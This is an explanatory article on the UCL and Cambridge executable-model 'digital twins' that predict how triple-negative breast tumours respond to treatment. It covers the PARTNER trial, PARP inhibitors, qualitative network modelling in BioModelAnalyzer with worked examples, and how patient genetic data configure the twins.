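# The UCL and Cambridge symbolic AI digital twins for choosing cancer treatment

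## The study and the cancer it addresses

In October 2026, a team at University College London (UCL) and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a computer program that simulates how an individual patient's breast tumour responds to drugs. The program is symbolic AI, meaning it reasons with explicit rules that people can read. The team sets it up with each patient's genetic data to create a "digital twin" of that patient's tumour. The paper, *Tumor digital twins uncover therapeutic strategies in triple-negative breast cancer*, appeared in *Cell Reports Medicine*. Victori is its first author, and Jasmin Fisher, professor of computational biology at the UCL Cancer Institute, led the study.

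In a test on 31 patients from PARTNER, a UK clinical trial, the twins correctly predicted in 74% of cases whether treatment would work. For 12 of the 13 patients whose cancer had not responded fully, the program proposed at least one extra drug treatment that might have improved the outcome, though none of these patients received the proposed treatments as part of the study.

Press accounts differ slightly on who did the work. Healthcare Today's *UCL researchers develop tool for aggressive blood cancers* (2026) credits the UCL team with building the twins. The Russian physician Ruslan Khusainov (Хусаинов), in *Цифровой двойник опухоли предсказал ответ на лечение* ("A tumour's digital twin predicted the response to treatment"), describes the program as joint work by UCL and Cambridge. The clinical side clearly came from Cambridge, whose university and hospital trust sponsored PARTNER. The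 Healthcare Today headline also wrongly refers to blood cancers, though the article itself is about a solid tumour of the breast.

### Triple-negative breast cancer

When a biopsy shows breast cancer, pathologists test the cells for three proteins. Two are receptors for the hormones oestrogen and progesterone, which can drive the cancer's growth. The third, HER2, sits on the cell surface and passes growth signals inward, and some tumours make far too much of it. Hormone treatments cut off the hormone signals, and drugs such as trastuzumab attach to HER2. Triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) lacks both hormone receptors and does not have raised HER2, so neither type of drug works against it. It tends to grow fast. According to Healthcare Today, it makes up around 15% of all breast cancers.

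The name "triple-negative" describes these tumours only by what they lack, and does so somewhat loosely. "Negative" for HER2 means that the level is not raised, so a negative tumour may still have some HER2. In *The PARTNER trial of neoadjuvant olaparib with chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer*, Abraham, Pinilla and colleagues (2024) list the HER2 staining scores of 550 patients, more than one in six of whom had a score of 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 3.

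Tumours that share this label vary a good deal in their biology. Some are basal-like, meaning that their cells make certain proteins typical of the outer layer of the milk ducts. Non-basal tumours share few of the biological and genomic features of basal-like ones and respond less well to most drug treatments, so Abraham and colleagues excluded them from their analysis. The trial used antibody stains to identify basal-like tumours, and its investigators accept that finer molecular tests would reclassify some of them.

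Tumours also differ in how many immune cells have moved into them. In PARTNER, treatment before surgery cleared all detectable invasive cancer in 65% of patients with very high numbers of these cells and in 48% of the others. MD Anderson's *Study may help predict response to chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer* links the response to particular types of macrophage, another immune cell, present before treatment. Cells within a single tumour can differ too. In *Modeling Drug Responses and Evolutionary Dynamics Using Patient-Derived Xenografts*, Eyal-Lubling, Guerrero-Romero and Manzano Garcia connect the variety of drug responses in pieces of patients' tumours grown in mice to differences within tumours as well as between them. A drug may kill most of the cells in such a tumour but leave a minority that regrows.

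Estimates of how dangerous the disease is vary with the patients studied. *Low-Dose and Long-Term Olaparib Treatment Sensitizes MDA-MB-231 and SUM1315 Triple-Negative Breast Cancers*, a laboratory study, opens by stating that almost 60% of patients relapse rapidly elsewhere in the body. In the PARTNER trial, about 86% of patients were alive and free of distant relapse after three years. The difference is partly due to selection, because the trial took only people whose cancer had not visibly spread, and 95% of them had tumours no more than 5 cm across. The trial's figure is the better guide for patients like those whose tumours the UCL team simulated.

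### Treatment before surgery, and how trials judge it

Doctors usually treat early TNBC with drugs before surgery, which is called neoadjuvant treatment. Habaka, Daly and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons for this order in *PARP Inhibitors in the Neoadjuvant Setting*. Shrinking the tumour makes the operation more manageable, and watching how it shrinks gives doctors information about the patient's prognosis that they could not get after removing it.

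For many years the standard drugs were an anthracycline and a taxane, which are two families of chemotherapy. Carboplatin, a platinum drug, was later added. Patients in PARTNER's comparison group received carboplatin with the taxane paclitaxel for four three-week cycles, then three cycles of anthracycline-based chemotherapy. They had surgery after about 21 weeks of treatment, and most went on to radiotherapy.

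Planning for PARTNER began in 2012, and its regimen did not include pembrolizumab, an antibody that releases a brake on immune cells. Regulators have since licensed the drug, after a trial named KEYNOTE-522, and Abraham and colleagues describe it as standard care for early TNBC, both before and after surgery, in people without an inherited BRCA mutation. The UCL team therefore checked its twins against results from an older treatment than a new patient would now expect.

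After surgery, a pathologist examines the removed tissue. If the breast tissue and lymph nodes contain no invasive cancer, the patient has had a pathological complete response (pCR). PARTNER's main measure was the proportion of patients with pCR. Two readers who did not know which treatment a patient had received reviewed each pathology report.

Trials favour pCR because it is known early and for nearly every patient. PARTNER had pCR results for 543 patients, each within months of starting treatment. Differences in survival take far longer to detect because the comparison depends on how many patients relapse, develop a second cancer or die. After a median follow-up of 38 months, only 110 of the 550 patients had done so. A trial that relied on these events would need many more years or many more patients.

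pCR is a useful early measure because it helps predict how individual patients will do later. Abraham and colleagues estimate that 90% of patients with pCR were alive at three years with no relapse or second cancer, compared with 70% of those without it. For survival alone, the figures were 96% and 83%. But pCR does not settle whether a patient is cured. About one in ten patients with pCR relapsed, developed a new cancer or died within three years, and most patients with cancer remaining at surgery did not. Khusainov likewise says that the twins predict the state of the tissue at surgery, not survival.

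People who responded to treatment may simply have had tumours that were easier to treat, so comparing their survival with that of people who did not respond does not show that a new drug which raises the pCR rate by ten points will lengthen lives to match. pCR is also a yes-or-no measure, so it does not distinguish a patient with a few surviving cancer cells from one whose tumour barely shrank. PARTNER also recorded a graded score of the remaining cancer, but as a secondary measure.

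### PARP inhibitors and synthetic lethality

Two of the three kinds of chemotherapy in the PARTNER regimen damage DNA. The third, paclitaxel, immobilises the fibres that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Carboplatin binds to DNA and causes breaks in one or both strands of the double helix. Anthracyclines prevent an enzyme that cuts DNA from rejoining the cut ends. Cancer cells are harmed more than most healthy cells because they divide often, and copying broken DNA can kill a cell. Whether it does depends on how well the cell can repair the damage first.

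Cells have several ways of repairing DNA, and two matter here. The first repairs breaks in a single strand. According to Habaka and colleagues, an enzyme called PARP1 attaches to the break and changes shape, which switches it on. It then splits a small molecule, NAD, and uses the pieces to build chains on itself and on the nearby DNA. Once these chains are in place, PARP1 works with the other enzymes that close the gap.

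The second route, homologous recombination, repairs breaks that go through both strands. These are harder to mend because neither strand is left whole to serve as a template, so the cell uses the duplicate chromosome it has just made in preparation for dividing. Enzymes trim the broken ends, and the protein RAD51 coats the exposed strands. RAD51 then finds the matching stretch on the intact copy and lines the two up so that the cell can rewrite the missing part accurately. This repair requires BRCA1, which acts early, once the cell has detected the break, and BRCA2, which helps to load RAD51 onto the DNA.

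PARP inhibitors, of which olaparib was the first, interfere with single-strand repair in two ways. They occupy the site where NAD binds to the enzyme, so the enzyme cannot build its chains. They also trap the enzyme on the DNA, and the machinery that copies DNA collapses when it runs into the trapped enzyme. In both cases, a single-strand break that the cell would normally have repaired becomes a double-strand break.

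Blocking PARP does limited harm to a healthy cell, since homologous recombination repairs the resulting double breaks. A cell without working BRCA1 or BRCA2 can also survive while PARP is active, because PARP closes most single breaks before they get worse. If a cell loses both PARP and BRCA function, damage builds up until it dies. Geneticists use the term synthetic lethality for cases like this, where a cell can survive losing either of two functions but not both. People who inherit a faulty BRCA gene usually still have one good copy in their healthy cells, while their tumours have often lost it. A drug that blocks PARP can therefore kill the tumour cells and spare most of the body.

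Clinical results support the idea in the patients for whom its prediction is clearest. The OlympiAD trial compared olaparib with standard chemotherapy in people with a BRCA mutation and metastatic breast cancer without raised HER2. *Theranostics for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, a review, gives the median time before the disease worsened or the patient died as 7.0 months on olaparib and 4.2 on chemotherapy. *Neoadjuvant Treatment for Triple Negative Breast Cancer*, another review, reports that olaparib cut the rate of worsening or death by 57% in patients with triple-negative disease and by 18% in the others.

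Most people with TNBC, however, have no such mutation. Estimates put the share with inherited faults at 10–15%, and one study found BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations in 19.5%. Abraham, Vallier and colleagues, in *Selected Abstracts from the 2018 NCRI Cancer Conference*, argued that basal-like tumours resemble those of BRCA carriers in some respects, and many do carry the DNA "scars" left by failed homologous recombination. A tumour can lose this repair route without any inherited fault, for instance by losing BRCA1 function as it develops. The resemblance raised hopes that PARP inhibitors would help a much wider group, if such losses were common enough.

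Giving PARP inhibitors to everyone with TNBC has not worked. In PARTNER, adding olaparib did not help patients without inherited BRCA mutations. The earlier BrighTNess trial tested a different PARP inhibitor, veliparib, in TNBC patients generally. Habaka and colleagues report its pCR rates: 31% with paclitaxel alone, 58% with paclitaxel and carboplatin, and 53% with all three drugs. Carboplatin raised the rate substantially, but adding veliparib made no apparent difference. A minority of patients may still have benefited without it showing in the average, and PARTNER's investigators have begun looking for markers that would identify them.

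### What to try when cancer remains

Even good chemotherapy leaves cancer behind in about half of patients. In PARTNER, 262 of the 543 people with a result at surgery did not have a complete response, and these patients have a worse outlook.

Doctors have some options at that point, including the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. In the CREATE-X trial, six months of capecitabine after surgery helped people with TNBC who had residual disease. A second trial, GEICAM–CIBOMA, found no improvement in TNBC as a whole but reported a benefit in the non-basal group. Doctors offer capecitabine because cancer remains, and the choice takes little account of why the particular tumour survived or which of its growth signals or repair routes kept it alive.

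Clinical trials are a slow way to find better-matched treatments. PARTNER needed 29 hospitals and more than five years of recruitment to answer essentially one question about one added drug, and its result was an average over hundreds of people whose tumours differed in the ways described above. Nobody could run such a trial for every plausible drug combination, let alone for every kind of tumour.

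Fisher's team set out to use the genetic data on one patient's tumour to work out which additional drug might eliminate a cancer that the standard treatment would leave behind. On a computer, the team can try one treatment after another on the same tumour, including combinations that no patient has taken. Healthcare Today reports that Fisher sees the program as an aid to doctors, who might reject its suggestions as too toxic but still be led by them to "a third option which they might otherwise not have arrived at".

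To help with the treatment studied in PARTNER, the suggestion would have to reach a doctor before surgery, because the extra drugs that the twins proposed are meant to change what the pathologist finds at the operation. The treatment before surgery lasts about five months, and the suggestion would preferably arrive before it began.

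## How the program represents a tumour as logical rules

Records of past patients offer little guidance on a drug combination that none of them took, so Fisher's program needs a model of how a cancer cell works to predict the combination's effect. Khusainov describes the model as a scheme of the interactions inside the cell, covering the processes that keep it growing and the ways a drug might act on them. The team wrote the scheme as logical rules.

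### Symbolic AI and executable models

A symbolic AI program applies fixed rules to statements that people have written in a formal language. It derives their consequences, and a reader can check each step. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting program may be very accurate, but its knowledge is stored in the weights, which nobody can simply read as a list of reasons.

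Language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots, gain a wide knowledge of biology from the text they are trained on, and the strongest can now reason through hard scientific problems. If a doctor asked one about a tumour, it would give an argument in words, but that argument might not match the computation that produced the answer. Khusainov makes a similar contrast, saying that the UCL program uses biological links its makers specified and that people can trace and check the steps from those links to a prediction.

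Rules also reduce the need for patient data. A program that learned from patients alone would need far more than 31 tumours to find out which of thousands of genes affect the response to chemotherapy. A rule-based model can take much of that knowledge from decades of laboratory experiments.

Biologists also simulate cells with differential equations, which are just as explicit as rules. Each equation describes how fast the amount of one protein changes, depending on the amounts of the others. Solving the equations gives each protein's concentration at every moment, but requires knowing how fast each protein forms, binds and breaks down. In a network of fifty proteins, most of these rates are unknown, and they may differ between cells in a dish and a tumour in a patient. Rules of the kind Fisher's group uses don't need these rates. They specify only which element acts on which, in what direction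 and roughly how strongly.

An executable model is a program whose rules a computer runs step by step to show how a biological system behaves. A textbook diagram of a signalling pathway can show the same interactions, but a reader cannot easily tell from it how cell division changes when a drug blocks two proteins whose effects meet further down the pathway. Chuang, Hall and colleagues (2015) give this as one reason for building executable models in *Drug Target Optimization in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia Using Innovative Computational Platform*. They add that the methods computer scientists use to verify software also work on these models. One such method, model checking, establishes what is true in every possible run of a program without running them all.

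Such a model is called AI even though no part of it has to learn. In the leukaemia model that Chuang and colleagues built, people read the research papers and wrote the rules. The computer then worked out the consequences of dozens of rules acting at once, which nobody can do reliably by eye.

### Fisher's earlier work

Fisher has worked on this idea for about two decades. In 2007 she and the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger published *Executable cell biology*. In the same year they and Marc Schaub introduced qualitative networks, a type of executable model for the signals inside cells. BioModelAnalyzer (BMA) is software for building and analysing these networks. Chuang and colleagues, including Fisher, describe their 2015 leukaemia model as BMA's first large real-world application.

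In *Executable cancer models*, Clarke and Fisher (2020) proposed extending executable models to represent an individual patient's tumour, and called such a model an avatar. Choosing a treatment means combining genomic profiles, microscope images, scans and protein measurements. They argue that an executable model can bring these data together in a form that experiments can test and clinicians can interpret. The article is a Perspective, a type of paper that argues for a direction of research, and the 2026 study tests that direction on real patients.

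The laboratory has kept building models since then. The Cambridge Stem Cell Institute's talk notice *Cancer Digital Twins* mentions a "growing library" of mechanistic models centred on signalling pathways. In 2026, a UCL Cancer Institute job advertisement for Fisher's group defined tumour digital twins as executable models of individual tumours.

The breast cancer twins clearly belong to this line of work, but the press accounts do not name the software that runs them, and neither Healthcare Today nor Khusainov mentions BMA. They also omit the number of nodes in the network, the pathways it covers and the publications behind its rules. The group's earlier papers on BMA show how a model of this type works, though the 2026 program may use different levels or rules.

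### Nodes, links and target functions

BMA is a graphical tool for biologists with no experience of computational modelling. The user drags cells and proteins onto a grid and draws links between them. An ordinary arrow means one element activates another, and an arrow ending in a bar means it inhibits the other. Each element is a node with a level, which is a small whole number. Levels range from 0 to 1 by default, but the user can widen the range, for instance to 0 for off, 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high.

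The arrows alone do not settle what happens to a node when several others act on it at once. For that, each node has a target function, a formula that gives the level towards which the node moves. Unless the user writes a different one, BMA applies this default:

target = average level of the activators − average level of the inhibitors

Suppose a protein has two activators, at levels 2 and 1, and one inhibitor at level 1. The activators average 1.5 and the inhibitor 1, so the difference is 0.5, which BMA rounds down to 0. The target must lie within the node's range, so a negative difference also counts as 0.

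At each step, a node's level rises by one if it is below its target, falls by one if it is above, and otherwise stays the same. All the nodes update at the same time, using the levels from the previous step. The updates involve no randomness, which Chuang and colleagues justify by treating each change of level as the sum of many molecular events over time, so that single random events can be ignored.

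A network whose nodes can only be on or off is called a Boolean network. Stuart Kauffman introduced this form in 1969 as a model of how genes control one another. Qualitative networks extend it by allowing more levels and by replacing purely logical rules with arithmetic. Researchers still use the simpler form. *Precision Therapeutics in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2026), for example, describes Boolean models of 41 patients, calibrated with data on how active each patient's genes were.

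### A worked example with two repair routes

A small invented network is enough to show the procedure. It has five nodes, each with levels 0 to 2. S is DNA damage from chemotherapy, and it stays at 2 throughout. P is repair that depends on PARP, and H is homologous recombination, the route that needs the BRCA genes. The user sets P and H to 2 if they work and to 0 if they do not. U is damage that the cell has failed to repair, and D is cell death. Only U and D can change during a run, and their target functions are:

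target of U = S − average of P and H

target of D = 2 if U is 2, otherwise 0

U uses BMA's default formula, with S as its only activator and P and H as its inhibitors. D uses a threshold formula, so the cell tolerates a moderate level of unrepaired damage but not a high one.

A cell with no unrepaired damage and no sign of dying starts with U and D both at 0. If both repair routes work, the average of P and H is 2, the target of U is 0, and nothing changes. If a PARP inhibitor brings P down to 0 while H stays at 2, the average falls to 1, so U rises to 1 and stops there. The target of D is still 0, and the cell lives. The outcome is the same for a cell with a faulty BRCA gene and no PARP inhibitor, where P is 2 and H is 0.

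If P and H are both 0, nothing offsets the damage and the target of U is 2. In the run, (U, D) goes from (0,0) to (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and then (2,2). D begins to rise only after U has reached 2, because each node's target depends on the levels before the move.

| P (PARP repair) | H (homologous recombination) | Target of U | Final (U, D) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | (0,0) | survives |
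| 0 | 2 | 1 | (1,0) | survives |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (1,0) | survives |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (2,2) | dies |

The network thus reproduces synthetic lethality, because the cell dies only when both routes are lost. A reader can also trace the prediction to its cause. D is 2 because U is 2, and U is 2 because neither repair route subtracts anything from S.

A Boolean version could predict the same deaths with the rule that U is on if S is on and both P and H are off, but a cell that had lost one route would look the same as one that had lost neither. A three-level model also records the extra damage in the cell that has lost one route, which would matter if the next drug added more.

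The formula for U gives the right outcomes, but it wrongly treats P and H as interchangeable. In a real cell, P mends single-strand breaks and H mends double-strand breaks. A more accurate network would have a separate node for each kind of break. It would give the same four outcomes in the table, but a different result for a drug that causes only double-strand breaks. Such a drug could kill a cell that lacks homologous recombination even while PARP was working, whereas the simple network would predict that the cell survives.

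### Stable states and cycles

Each of the four runs ends in a stable state, a set of levels that no longer changes when the computer applies the rules again. The modeller interprets this state as the cell's behaviour under the given conditions, which in this example is either survival or death.

Some networks never settle. Suppose protein A activates protein B, B inhibits A, and each has level 0 or 1. The target of A is 1 − B, and the target of B is A. Starting from (A, B) = (0,0), the pair moves to (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) and back to (0,0), and repeats this cycle forever. Cells contain loops of this kind. For example, the protein p53, which responds to DNA damage, raises the level of MDM2, which causes the cell to destroy p53.

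Every run ends in either a stable state or a cycle. The network has a finite number of possible states, so a long enough run must return to one it has already visited. Because the rules are deterministic, the run then repeats the same sequence of states.

The outcome of a run can also depend on its starting point. For example, two genes that switch each other off can settle with either one on. One simulation covers only one starting point, so BMA offers a stability analysis that covers all of them. It searches for a proof that the network always ends in the same stable state, and if it finds one, it displays the final level of every node. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, either two runs that end differently or one that ends in a cycle.

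A network of realistic size, with 54 nodes at three levels each, has 3⁵⁴ possible starting states, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which is too many to try individually. A proof can sometimes proceed one node at a time instead. In the invented network with both repair routes lost, the target of U is 2 whatever the level of D, so U must reach 2 from any starting state. Once U is 2, the target of D is 2, so D must also reach 2. This argument covers all nine combinations of U and D.

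A network with only one possible end point reaches the same final result whatever its earlier history. In the example, this means that a dead cell can come back to life. If H is set back to 2 when the cell is dead at (2,2), the target of U drops to 1, and the pair moves through (1,2) and (1,1) to (1,0). It therefore makes more sense to read D as the strength of the signals pushing a cell towards death than as death itself. Chuang and colleagues interpret the behaviours in their leukaemia network this way, with each level standing for the presence of markers linked to that behaviour.

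### The chronic myeloid leukaemia model

Chronic myeloid leukaemia suits this kind of model because it consistently starts with the same event. Chromosomes 9 and 22 exchange pieces, fusing two genes into one called Bcr-Abl, whose protein drives the cell to multiply. The disease begins with a relatively manageable chronic phase and, without treatment, ends in a fatal phase called blast crisis. Imatinib and similar drugs block the Bcr-Abl protein, but the leukaemia can become resistant to them.

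Chuang and colleagues used 160 publications to build a network of 54 nodes. The nodes are 37 genes, 6 receptors, 6 signalling molecules that act on the cell from outside, and 5 cell behaviours. The behaviours are proliferation, self-renewal, growth arrest, differentiation (developing into a mature blood cell) and apoptosis (programmed cell death). The paper reports 104 interactions between the nodes in its abstract but 81 in its results section, and does not explain the difference.

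Every node had levels from 0 to 2. Most genes kept the default target function, except that the team rounded the result to the nearest whole number. The default would hold a gene with only inhibitors at 0 for ever, so for these genes the team subtracted the average of the inhibitors from a fixed maximum. Such a gene is active unless something holds it down. Other formulas reflect particular findings. For β-catenin, a protein that the model associates with blast crisis, the formula is:

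target of β-catenin = Bcr-Abl + 1 − Axin2 − GSK3B

The rule subtracts Axin2 and GSK3B because both help the cell destroy β-catenin. With Bcr-Abl at 2 and both inhibitors at 1, the target is 1. If either inhibitor falls to 0, the target rises to 2.

The team used this one network to represent healthy cells and both phases of the disease, changing only the settings. A healthy cell has Bcr-Abl fixed at 0. In the chronic phase Bcr-Abl starts at 2 and β-catenin at 0, and in blast crisis Bcr-Abl starts at 2 with no restriction on β-catenin. The digital twins extend the same idea, with settings that come from one patient's data. With outside signals at a moderate level, the leukaemia network gave these results:

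| Cell | Growth arrest | Self-renewal | Apoptosis | Proliferation | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chronic phase | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blast crisis | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These levels match the known course of the disease, but the team had adjusted the target functions by hand until the network reproduced experimental data. Seven published findings that the team had not used to build or refine the network provided a fairer check.

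One of these findings was that, in experiments on leukaemia cells, blocking the protein Ras, STAT5 or PI3K alone did not cause apoptosis, but blocking them in combination did. In the network, disabling any one of the three left apoptosis at 0, and disabling any two raised it to 1. Another was that imatinib makes fewer leukaemia cells divide. When the team simulated the drug by lowering the constant in Bcr-Abl's target function from 2 to 1, proliferation also fell from 2 to 1.

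Six of the seven findings matched the network's results directly. The exception involved erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that can protect leukaemia cells from imatinib. The experiment implied that changing the EPO level should alter apoptosis, but in the network it did not. Individual proteins linked to apoptosis did change, but too little to move the apoptosis node by a whole level. Chuang and colleagues nevertheless count all seven findings as essentially in agreement.

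Passing six out of seven tests is encouraging, but the set is small and the team chose it. Most of the tests check only whether a behaviour rises, falls or stays the same, so a faulty network could pass some by luck. The team says its model matches experiments more closely than an earlier Boolean model of leukaemia because it has extra levels and more flexible formulas. The earlier model was of a different type of leukaemia, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra levels helped.

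The team then used the network to look for weak points, first by removing genes in pairs. In chronic-phase cells, removing 702 of the 1,225 pairs in the results table changed none of the five behaviours. The team singled out the pair of Ras and Bcl-xL, a protein that protects cells from apoptosis. Removing both brought chronic-phase cells close to normal and left healthy cells unaffected. Removing Bcr-Abl could restore the healthy pattern completely, but this follows from how the team defined a healthy cell.

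A drug can also stop two proteins from interacting without disabling either one. To simulate this, the team removed pairs of links. In 6,240 trials, the team reports only five pairs whose removal reduced proliferation and increased growth arrest in diseased cells. The link from Bcr-Abl to a protein called CrkL appears repeatedly in the examples, and the team proposes CrkL as a possible drug target.

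Chuang and colleagues were surprised that so many removals had no effect, and concluded that leukaemia cells are robust because several pathways support their growth and survival. But part of this robustness may come from the model's arithmetic. If a node has five activators at level 2 and one of them drops to 0, the average falls from 2 to 1.6, which rounds back to 2. The EPO test had already shown that small changes can disappear before they affect a cell's behaviour.

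Healthy and diseased cells differed more clearly when the team changed the outside signals. Removing the signalling protein interleukin-3 together with either EPO or growth hormone stopped healthy cells from growing. Of the signals the team varied, leukaemia cells responded only to the loss of interleukin-3, which lowered their proliferation from 2 to 1. This agrees with the general view that leukaemia cells depend less on outside signals as the disease advances, but suggests that they still partly depend on interleukin-3.

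The team also ran 175 simulations that combined imatinib with inhibitors of other proteins. Only one combination moved chronic-phase cells most of the way back to normal without affecting healthy ones. It paired imatinib with a drug against the Bcl-2 family of survival proteins, which includes Bcl-xL. Proliferation fell to 1 and apoptosis rose to 1, while differentiation kept switching between 0 and 1. Results varied in blast crisis. Laboratory researchers had already described this combination, so the result is better evidence of the network's accuracy than of its ability to find new treatments. The team's work was entirely computational, and they did not test their newer proposals, such as targeting Ras and Bcl-xL together, in living cells.

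With imatinib alone, the network had no stable state, and apoptosis and differentiation kept switching between 0 and 1. A modeller has to decide how to interpret such a cycle, and when the outcome is yes or no, as with pCR, that decision could turn a predicted failure into a predicted success. The press accounts of the breast cancer twins do not cover whether cycles occur or how the team handles them.

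### What the simplification loses

Whole-number levels can represent dose only crudely. The leukaemia model represents imatinib by lowering one constant from 2 to 1, which cannot distinguish between two doses a doctor might prescribe. In the invented repair network, a user could represent a weaker course of chemotherapy by setting S to 1. U could then never rise above 1, and the cell would survive even if it had lost both repair routes. The prediction therefore depends on someone's judgement of whether a real course of carboplatin corresponds to 1 or 2.

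The steps of a run have no fixed length in hours or days either. A differential equation for the same repair network might read:

d*U*/d*t* = *k*S − *a*P*U* − *b*H*U*

Here *k* is the rate at which damage appears, and *a* and *b* describe how quickly the two routes repair it. If researchers could measure all three in a patient's tumour, they could calculate how long unrepaired damage takes to reach a lethal level and what a delayed dose would do. The version with levels gives only the order of events.

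The program may not capture even the order of treatment. PARTNER patients received carboplatin and paclitaxel first and an anthracycline later. If a network has a single stable state for each combination of settings, switching off the first two drugs to simulate the anthracycline removes their effect from the final result. A modeller could switch on all the drugs together, but no patient in the trial received them that way.

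A model of one typical cell also leaves out the differences between the cells in a tumour, even though a resistant minority is enough to prevent a pCR. The notice from the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute shows that Fisher recognises this problem. It says that cancers evolve, producing varied tumours and resistance to treatment. BMA users can place several cells on the grid and connect them, but the cell outlines don't affect the calculation, so users have to represent every difference between the cells with separate nodes and rules. The immune cells linked to better responses in PARTNER would also need their own nodes.

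The rules may be wrong or incomplete. Khusainov points out that a clearly explained hypothesis can still be wrong, because the error may lie in the biological scheme, in missing data or in an assumption about how a drug acts. An omission can reverse a prediction. Suppose the cell in the invented network has a third repair route, R, which works at level 2 and counts equally with P and H. With P and H at 0, the average of the three is about 0.67 and the target of U is about 1.33, which rounds to 1, so the cell survives instead of dying.

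People can find and correct such an error because they can inspect and change any rule, then run the model again. It is harder to know which rule to doubt when experiments disagree or nobody has done the relevant one. Building networks by hand also takes a lot of reading; the leukaemia model drew on 160 publications. The UCL Cancer Institute says that Fisher's laboratory wants to use language models and machine learning to build networks automatically from scientific knowledge and large cancer datasets, and to check them with formal reasoning. This could bring far more published evidence into a model. Formal checks can confirm that a network reproduces the experiments in its specification, but they cannot detect mistakes in those experiments.

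## How a patient's genetic data become a digital twin

A modeller can represent different tumours with one network by changing its settings, as Chuang and colleagues did for the phases of leukaemia. The settings of the breast cancer twins come from genetic data on 31 PARTNER patients. Healthcare Today calls these data a "detailed genetic fingerprint", and Khusainov refers to the genetic features of the particular tumour. Neither account lists the measurements, gives the sample dates or explains which findings the team left out.

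### What a genetic fingerprint can contain

In forensic science, a genetic fingerprint is a pattern in DNA that identifies a person. Cancer researchers care more about how the tumour's DNA differs from the DNA the patient was born with, and about inherited faults such as those in the BRCA genes. They usually draw on three kinds of data:

- **Mutations** change the sequence of a gene. A mutation may destroy the protein, leave it working as before or lock it in an active state.
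- **Copy-number changes** alter how many copies of a gene the cell has. The normal number is two, but a tumour can lose both copies or gain dozens.
- **Gene expression** is the amount of RNA the cell makes from each gene, a rough guide to how much of the protein it produces.

These data can conflict for the same gene. For example, a tumour can silence BRCA1 by attaching chemical tags to it. The sequence then looks normal, and the loss shows up only as low expression or in a test for the tags.

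In TNBC, expression may be the most informative of the three. *Prognostic and molecular multi-platform analysis of CALGB 40603 (Alliance)* examined DNA and RNA from 238 tumours in one clinical trial and 448 in three other datasets. Mutations and copy number added little or nothing to statistical models of the patients' survival. Expression did improve the models, including expression that indicated activity by immune cells (T cells and B cells). However, the models predicted survival, not whether a given drug would work, and they mostly added up each feature's separate contribution. A logical network can combine features, so a repair fault that matters little by itself may become decisive once a drug blocks the other repair route.

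A study of olaparib in cancer cell lines, *Unmatched Cell Line Collections Are Not Optimal*, found a similar pattern. Cells with high PARP1 expression tended to be more sensitive to the drug, while PARP1 copy number and BRCA mutations did not predict response. The correlation with expression was weak (−0.22) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in sensitivity between cell lines. Collections of unrelated cell lines are also a poor guide to how patients with BRCA faults respond, according to the study.

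A twin meant to guide treatment before surgery also needs a biopsy taken before the drugs begin. For patients with pCR, the tumour data cannot have come from the operation, because no invasive cancer was left to sample. The other patients still had cancer at surgery, but a twin built from that tissue would describe cells that had already survived treatment, so its prediction that treatment would fail would be much less impressive.

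### From a general network to one tumour

Fisher's group has published its method in detail for a different cancer, lung adenocarcinoma. *Virtual Tumors Enable Prediction of Personalized Therapeutic Combinations* (Clarke, Barker and colleagues, 2026) describes a BMA model that the group set up to represent individual lines of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. The paper appeared four months before the breast cancer paper and is the best available guide to the group's method, though the breast cancer program may work differently.

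The team began with a general network of 160 nodes and 360 links, drawn from 171 research papers. Each node has a level from 0 to 3, where 0 is very low activity, 1 is normal, 2 is elevated and 3 is very high. The team adjusted the target functions to fit results from 69 experimental conditions in 26 other papers. The finished network matched the direction of the experimental results in 91% of cases. This is a weak test because, as with the leukaemia network, the team had tuned the network on the same results.

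To turn this network into a model of a particular cell line, the team looks up the line's mutations in public databases. They fix a gene's node at 0 if a mutation disables the gene or the cell has lost it, and at 3 if a mutation activates it. This constant replaces the node's target function, so the nodes that normally control it no longer affect it. The team models a drug the same way, by fixing its target at 0. The remaining nodes keep their target functions, which are the same for every cell line, and the computer calculates the levels they reach. If the network cycles or has several possible end points, the team takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest levels.

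The same steps can turn the invented repair network into twins of three imaginary patients. In that network, S is DNA damage from chemotherapy, P and H are the two repair routes, U is unrepaired damage and D is cell death. Suppose it also has a node K, a survival signal that helps damaged cells hold out. K normally follows a growth signal from outside the cell, which keeps it at 1. The rule for death becomes:

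target of D = 2 if U is greater than K, otherwise 0

With K at 1, the cell still dies only if U reaches 2. Patient A's tumour has a mutation that disables BRCA2, so H is 0. Patient B's tumour has no mutation in any gene the network covers. Patient C's tumour has both the BRCA2 mutation and an activating mutation in K, so H is 0 and K is 2. Chemotherapy sets S to 2, a PARP inhibitor sets P to 0, and a drug against K sets K to 0 even if the gene has an activating mutation.

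| Patient | Settings | Chemotherapy alone | With PARP inhibitor | With drug against K | With both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H = 0 | survives | dies | dies | dies |
| B | none | survives | survives | survives | dies |
| C | H = 0, K = 2 | survives | survives | dies | dies |

Patients A and C have the same BRCA2 mutation, but the PARP inhibitor works only for A. In C's tumour, chemotherapy and the PARP inhibitor raise U to 2, which is still not greater than K. The drug against K lowers the threshold to 0, so even the moderate damage from chemotherapy alone is enough to kill the cell. A program can search for additional treatments by switching off one node after another in a tumour that survived the standard drugs.

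The example assumes that the drug against K still works on the mutated protein. Some mutations change a protein's shape so that a drug no longer binds to it. The modeller would then have to leave K at 2 despite the drug. The modeller cannot determine from the network which case applies.

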